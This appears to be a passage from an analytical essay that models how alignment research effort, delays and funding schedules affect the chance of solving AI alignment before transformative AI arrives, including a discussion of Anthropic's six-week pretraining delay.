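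They also differ when there is more than one test. For example, two companies might both build transformative AI in five years, relying on the same 24,900 researcher-years of work. If success depends on an unknown threshold, the research is enough for both or for neither, so there is a 26% chance that both succeed. If each company instead has an independent 26% chance, the chance that both succeed is only 7%.

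Both kinds of uncertainty are probably present, since nobody knows how much research alignment needs, and some training runs may turn out better than others even with the same amount of research. A forecaster can include both in a model, as long as they don't count the same doubt twice. If the requirement is log-normal with σ = 1.8, and the forecaster adds a bell-shaped success curve of the same width around it, the total σ becomes 2.5 and the probability before conditioning rises from 28% to 34%. The higher figure is right only if the second spread represents luck that would remain even if we knew the true requirement.

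### Risk that accumulates month by month

The threshold and the S-curve both test preparation at a single moment. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, the danger instead builds up over the 18-month development period described earlier. If F is the capability of the best model, running from 0 to 1 over this period, the monthly hazard of catastrophe is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having such a model in use for a month. The second is the danger of each step to a stronger model, so its total over the period depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. S now stands for safety knowledge, measured so that adding ln 2 to S halves both dangers. No amount of knowledge brings the hazard to zero, so there is no longer a threshold at which the problem counts as solved.

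The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's proposals for regulating American AI companies, *How to pace the US frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the risk at 75% (H = 1.386) if development proceeds at full speed, and at about 40% (H = 0.511) if a regulator caps each company's risk on the advice of outside assessors.

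To learn how productive safety research is, Gan treats this regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power. If each month adds σ to knowledge, the pause multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12σ). Waiting adds 0.018 of its own, because the first model is already slightly dangerous. So

0.018 + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

and σ is 0.086. A month of ordinary safety research therefore removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

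In the resulting model, unfinished safety research can lower the risk substantially, but equal gains in productivity don't lower it equally. If safety research achieved nothing, the risk at full speed would be 99.6%. It is 93.5% at half the fitted productivity and 75% at the full fitted value. The first half of the productivity lowers the risk by six percentage points and the second half by nearly 19, because catastrophe remains very likely until the hazard has fallen a lot.

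More research still helps after that. In one of Gan's plans, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats the original development schedule. Computing power has grown by then, so the schedule needs a smaller share of it and the company can put the rest into safety. At the fitted productivity, this plan lowers the risk to 2%.

### How much depends on the starting judgments

Productivity of 0.57 times the fitted value, the minimum from the earlier section, doesn't guarantee that a regulator can keep both the ceiling on monthly risk and the limit on delay. That minimum was calculated as if the company could devote all its computing power to safety for the whole 30 months and still finish developing its models. Gan proves that the plan described above works from 0.69 upwards, but doesn't settle whether both limits can be kept between 0.57 and 0.69. If half of all safety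 knowledge stops applying as models become stronger, that plan needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity.

Gan calls the inputs judgments, not estimates, and notes that one group of forecasters gives a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, while surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5% to 10%. A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), tests how much the inputs matter. Changing the risk after the pause from 40% to 30% raises the fitted σ from 0.086 to 0.117, and changing it to 50% lowers σ to 0.060.

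The first three rows below are Gan's results. The others come from his formula with the changed judgments and the original ceiling of 4.9% a month for the whole industry.

| Judgment | Minimum productivity, as a share of the fitted value |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.57 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 0.50 |
| Full-speed risk is 25%, and the ceiling falls in proportion | 0.57 |
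| Full-speed risk is 25%, and the ceiling stays the same | 0.35 |
| The pause lowers the risk to 30% | 0.48 |
| The pause lowers the risk to 50% | 0.73 |

The 0.57 is therefore less robust than the third row suggests. It stays constant in that row only because the regulator becomes stricter as the danger shrinks. With a fixed ceiling, the answer depends equally on the full-speed risk and on what a year of extra research would achieve, which no one has measured.

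The main question in the second paper is whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from research on making AI more capable. The answer hardly changes with the judgments. Taking computing power from customers is better if they would receive more than 63.5% of it once development is finished, and this cutoff stays between 62% and 64.5% when the effect of the pause changes.

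The estimated level of risk depends heavily on the assumptions. Under the best plan that takes computing power only from customers, within a fixed limit on lost services, the probability of catastrophe is 51%. It falls to 43% if the pause is more effective and rises to 58% if the pause is less effective. If the full-speed risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. A hazard model fitted to someone's judgments is better for comparing plans than for estimating how dangerous AI is.

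### The three versions on one example

The next table applies all three versions to the base case. The S-curve is E / (E + 70,000). The threshold version uses the same curve as the distribution of R, and removes the cases in which researchers would already have finished. In the hazard version, each doubling of total effort halves the danger, and the scale makes the chance of avoiding catastrophe 50% at 70,000 researcher-years:

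P(no catastrophe) = exp(−ln 2 × 70,000 / E)

| Transformative AI arrives | Total effort | Threshold | S-curve | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10,000 | 0% | 12.5% | 1% |
| In 5 years | 24,900 | 16% | 26% | 14% |
| In 10.7 years | 70,000 | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| In 15 years | 154,000 | 64% | 69% | 73% |

Of the three versions, the hazard version gives the lowest chance of a good outcome at five years and the highest at 15. With only 10,000 researcher-years done, the hazard is so high that catastrophe is almost certain. The first doubling of effort halves the hazard but adds only eight percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The next three doublings add 21, 25 and 19 points. Partial work can therefore lower the hazard without making much difference to the outcome.

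The hazard column also rises from 0 to 1 as effort grows, so it too is the cumulative distribution function of a possible R. A threshold model in which R has that distribution would reproduce the column exactly, as long as all the danger comes at one level of effort.

A single threshold distribution no longer works if the danger lasts for some time. Suppose the danger begins in five years and lasts for two, at a yearly rate that would add up to a 50% risk over those two years if total effort stayed at 70,000. Research continues during that time, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 20%, compared with 14% if all the danger came at the start. If the dangerous period lasts four years at the same yearly rate, the chance falls to 6%. But if the danger comes from the steps to stronger models, and the same steps are spread over four years instead of two, the chance rises to 25%. Total effort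 when the danger begins is 24,900 in every case, so one threshold distribution can't produce all these answers.

The threshold version estimates whether researchers will finish a defined piece of work before a deadline. It needs the fewest inputs and is the natural choice if "solved" has a clear meaning. The S-curve gives the probability of a good outcome if transformative AI arrives when the field has reached a given level of preparation. A forecaster can estimate it without believing that the research has a definite end point, but the 26% is then the probability of a good outcome, not of finishing the research. The hazard version estimates how much danger people pass through on the way, which a regulator needs to know when choosing how fast development should go. It also needs the most information, including how the danger rises with capability and how much of it each month of research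 removes.

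## What more effort or more time would add

We can use the model for a decision by changing one input and seeing how much the completion probability changes. With the log-uniform requirement, the base case gives a 23% chance of finishing in time. People can try to raise that chance by doing more research before the deadline or by pushing the deadline back.

### Effort, delay and growth

Raising total effort at arrival by 10%, from 24,900 to 27,400 researcher-years, adds 2.4 percentage points to the probability that enough research is done in time. That takes about 500 additional researchers working for all five years. If transformative AI instead arrives a year later and research continues as before, total effort reaches 29,900 researcher-years and the probability rises by 4.7 points. If the field's headcount grows by 50% a year instead of 20%, total effort reaches 39,700 researcher-years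 and the probability rises by 12 points.

| Requirement | Base case | 10% more effort | One-year delay | 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10,000 to 490,000 | 23.4% | +2.4 | +4.7 | +12.0 |
| Pareto, α = 0.36 | 27.7% | +2.4 | +4.5 | +11.1 |
| Log-normal over remaining work, σ = 1.8 | 21.9% | +2.6 | +5.0 | +12.8 |
| Log-normal over remaining work, σ = 0.7 | 2.3% | +1.5 | +3.4 | +13.4 |

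The gains differ much less than the starting probabilities. A forecaster who uses the Pareto distribution and one who uses the narrow log-normal differ by a factor of twelve on the chance of finishing in time, but both expect faster growth to add 11 to 13 percentage points, so they may still agree on what to do.

Under the log-uniform distribution, 10% more total effort raises the probability as much as a delay of ln 1.1 / ln 1.2, or 0.52 years, and the faster growth raises it as much as a delay of 2.6 years. Growth and delay also reinforce each other. At 50% growth, a one-year delay adds 9 percentage points instead of 4.7, because many more researchers are at work in the extra year. But the effect of growth takes time to build, so it adds little if transformative AI arrives in two years.

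This conversion ignores serial work, which Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* compares to building a skyscraper one storey at a time. Extra years help such work much more than extra staff. Suppose that, independently of R, there is a 40% chance that the remaining work needs more than five years however many people do it, and a 35% chance that it needs more than six. Then 10% more effort adds 1.5 percentage points and a one-year delay adds 4.2, so the delay adds almost three times as much as the effort, instead of about twice as much. This assumes that alignment research continues during the delay, since a pause that stopped it too would add nothing in this model.

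The size of these gains depends on how much each doubling of effort raises the chance of finishing, which is 18 percentage points in the log-uniform base case. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* proposes a lower baseline for problems in general, a 10% chance of a solution for each doubling of resources. It argues that few problems are ten times more or less tractable than that. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the resources for a 10% chance of a solution, while one ten times more tractable would be solved with a single doubling. With the 10% baseline, the chance of finishing in five years is 13%, and a one-year delay adds 2.6 points.

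The post makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. One commenter cites a description of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as seeing no promising way to attack the core of alignment. If that is right, the next doubling would probably add much less than 10 points.

### Why one contribution is rarely decisive

The weak step in one argument for joining the field is the assumption that we know how much work alignment will take. Some people argue, roughly, that alignment is not on track but a determined push would finish it, so nearly all the value of solving it depends on that push.

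To see how much this matters, suppose that R is log-uniform between a lowest value A and a highest value H, and that everyone else will do E researcher-years by the deadline. The chance that this is enough is ln(E/A) / ln(H/A). A contribution that raises the total to E′ changes the chance to ln(E′/A) / ln(H/A). Subtracting one from the other gives the chance that the contribution is decisive:

ln(E′/E) / ln(H/A)

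A small contribution raises the probability by about 1 / (E × ln(H/A)) per researcher-year. The wider the range of plausible requirements, the less likely a given contribution is to make the difference between too little research and enough. If we knew that R was between 20,000 and 30,000 researcher-years, 10% more effort would add 24 percentage points. With the base-case range it adds 2.4, and if the upper limit is 21.5 million researcher-years it adds 1.2.

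A researcher who joins the field for five years has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being the reason that alignment is finished in time. That chance is small, but it may still justify a career, given what is at stake.

A single estimate of the difficulty can also make extra work look less important than it is. If R were known to be 70,000, the extra 10% would achieve nothing, whereas at 26,000 it would turn certain failure into certain success. Using a distribution for R avoids both understating and overstating the value of extra work.

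More uncertainty does not always make a contribution less decisive. It does when a log-uniform range stretches further around the expected effort. With a log-normal of fixed median, though, a wider spread can make a contribution more decisive, because cases easy enough for researchers to finish become more likely. For the remaining work in the base case, 10% more total effort adds 1.5 percentage points with σ = 0.7, 2.8 with σ = 1.4 and 1.9 with σ = 3. The gain is largest when σ is about equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the median remaining work and the work researchers will do, which here is ln(60,000 / 14,900), or 1.4.

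Another objection is that extra work rarely decides whether people ever solve a problem and usually just brings the solution forward. This is the better way to think about most research, and the benefit of extra work is then smooth even if we know how difficult the problem is. It doesn't apply to a problem that people must solve by a fixed date, because in this model a solution that arrives earlier but still too late is worth nothing.

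Uncertainty about the arrival date makes the benefit of extra effort smooth again. Suppose we know that R is 40,000, which the field reaches in 7.6 years at 20% growth. If total effort were 10% higher throughout, researchers would finish in 7.1 years. The extra effort changes the outcome only if transformative AI arrives between those two dates. If the arrival date follows an exponential distribution with a median of five years, the probability of that is 2.6%.

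### Early and late arrivals

A fixed amount of extra work is a larger share of the total if transformative AI comes early. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt used this to argue that the field might be neglecting the case where AI arrives within 20 years in favour of the case where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Only people already working can help if AI comes early, whereas many others will have time to prepare if it comes late.

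He compared the two cases by multiplying three ratios:

(chance of soon / chance of later) × (relevance of work on soon / relevance of work on later) × (total effort if later / total effort if soon)

The middle ratio accounts for researchers having a better idea of what will be useful if AI is near. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so direct work on the early case came out about three times as valuable, even though that case was much less likely. The estimates varied so much that combining the lowest gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153.

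Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher permanently. The benefit of that 1% doesn't depend on the arrival date, just as having 10% more effort at arrival adds 2.4 percentage points to the log-uniform result whether arrival is five or ten years away. The comparison between the earlier and later cases then depends only on their relative likelihood and how much past work each has had, since a small body of work is easier to enlarge by 1%. The median estimates give an earlier-to-later value ratio of 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between his two models.

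We can use the base case to test the first model. The next table shows how many percentage points 1,000 extra researcher-years would add to the probability if researchers finish them before transformative AI arrives.

| Requirement | Arrival in 2 years | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10,000 to 490,000 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Pareto, α = 0.36 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
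| Log-normal over remaining work, σ = 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Log-normal over remaining work, σ = 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The first three rows support Cotton-Barratt. Under the log-uniform distribution, an arrival in ten years would have to be about four times as likely as one in two years to deserve the same attention. The last row reverses the conclusion, because someone who is confident that alignment needs tens of thousands more researcher-years should expect an extra thousand to make almost no difference if transformative AI arrives in two years. He warns that his conclusions could change substantially if returns diminish at a different rate.

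A commenter on the tractability post gives a good example of how doubling spending can help more when spending is already high. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have solved the problem, because neither sum would pay for distributing doses to billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

When the arrival date is uncertain, extra work can matter most in cases where success is unlikely. In the five-date timeline from the hand calculation, arrivals in 10 or 20 years account for two thirds of the completion probability. But 1,000 extra researcher-years, all finished within a year, would add 1.2 percentage points to that probability, and 71% of the gain comes from arrivals in one or two years. Using the average effort at arrival, about 63,000 researcher-years, to calculate the gain would give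 only 0.4 percentage points, because the one late date dominates the average. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point in saying that his third ratio should use the average of one divided by total effort.

In his 2015 estimates, the case for preparing for early AI had to overcome odds of more than four to one against AI coming soon. Most of the forecasts from late 2026 put AI before 2035, inside his early period, so likelihood now favours that case too. The choice is now more often between preparing for AI in two years and preparing for it in ten. Forethought thinks that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, and that direct work best suits the shorter end of that range. This fits the first three rows of the table, but a forecaster who believes the fourth should prepare for the longer end.

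### A spending model from 2021

Funders face a related choice between spending on research now and investing the money to pay for more research later. A model from 2021 searches for the best spending schedule when the amount needed to make AGI safe and the date of AGI both follow log-normal distributions. Funders start with a fixed amount of capital and decide once a decade how much of it to spend. If they have paid for enough research when AGI arrives, their benefit is the logarithm of their remaining capital. If they haven't, everyone dies and the benefit is zero.

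If the median AGI date is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that if AGI still hasn't come. If the median is a century away, the best rate is zero for 50 years and then about 1%.

The author admits that the model is wrong and hopes only that it is right "in the ways that matter". The model assumes that all donors act as one, that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, and that only one extinction event is possible. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value and the best spending rates were much higher, sometimes reaching the whole budget, so the exact percentages mean little. Both versions favoured faster spending when AGI was closer. Cook and Corlouer reached the same result in 2022, with higher rates.

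A reader pointed out that the field seemed to be shorter of people than money, so the author tried replacing capital with labour. If the field has 1% of the labour it needs, recruiting and training earn a 20% return, and the median AGI date is 2050, the best plan in this model is to devote all labour to building up the field until 2050, and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. The author wasn't sure that the model handled labour correctly, since researchers don't disappear after one decade's work.

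A plan to recruit first and do research later depends on having decades to wait. In the base case, if the field only recruited for five years, it would still be at 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work, with no chance of having finished.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no particular incident caused it, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January.

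If transformative AI arrived the full six weeks later and alignment research continued, the completion probability would rise by 0.5 points. The real delay is probably much shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that dangerous capabilities will arrive a median of two to three days later, though he thinks this slightly understates the delay. At 4.7 points a year, two to three days would add about 0.03 points, which is less than a tenth of the sampling error of a simulation with 10,000 draws.

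The figure is so small mainly because other research continues. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as saying that smaller-scale work will make up some of the delay, "but far from all". That doesn't necessarily conflict with Lifland's estimate, because one model can come out weeks late without much slowing the research that leads to its successors.

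Amodei also proposes a waiting period, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try this for 14 days. The table converts Lifland's median estimates of the resulting delay into percentage points. Lifland assumes that companies keep up the waiting period throughout the acceleration in AI research. The delay depends on which milestone is treated as the deadline.

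| Measure | Delay to the deadline | Gain in completion probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | 2 to 3 days | 0.03 points |
| 14-day wait, deadline at SAR | About 2 weeks | 0.2 points |
| 14-day wait, deadline at TED-AI | About 4 weeks | 0.4 points |
| 60- to 90-day wait, deadline at SAR | About 2 months | 0.8 points |
| 60- to 90-day wait, deadline at TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months | 1.4 to 2 points |

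The 0.03 points do not include the effect of the staff that Anthropic is moving. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. If 100 of them did alignment research that met the stated standard for five years, they would add 500 researcher-years and 0.5 points, many times the effect of the delay. If only a quarter of them worked on alignment itself, the gain would be about 0.1 points. Some of this gain may already be counted in the base case, in which the field grows by 20%, or about 360 people, over the next year.

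The calculation also assumes that one company can change the arrival date. If a competitor would have built transformative AI first anyway, a delay at Anthropic adds no time for alignment research. But competitors might follow its example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices spread partly through recruitment, because companies notice when candidates turn them down for a more responsible employer. Nobody has a good estimate of how much delay this would produce.

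The model also cannot include the benefit of making one particular system safer. Anthropic wants the six weeks partly to improve the alignment of its next AI model, which could prevent harm even if the wider problem remains unsolved. Gan's hazard model would include that benefit, which is one reason a 12-month pause looks so valuable in it.

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. The base case is closer to Lifland's view. Raising the completion probability from 23% to 90% by delay alone would take about 14 extra years if the field grew by 20% a year, or between five and six if it grew by 50% a year from now on.
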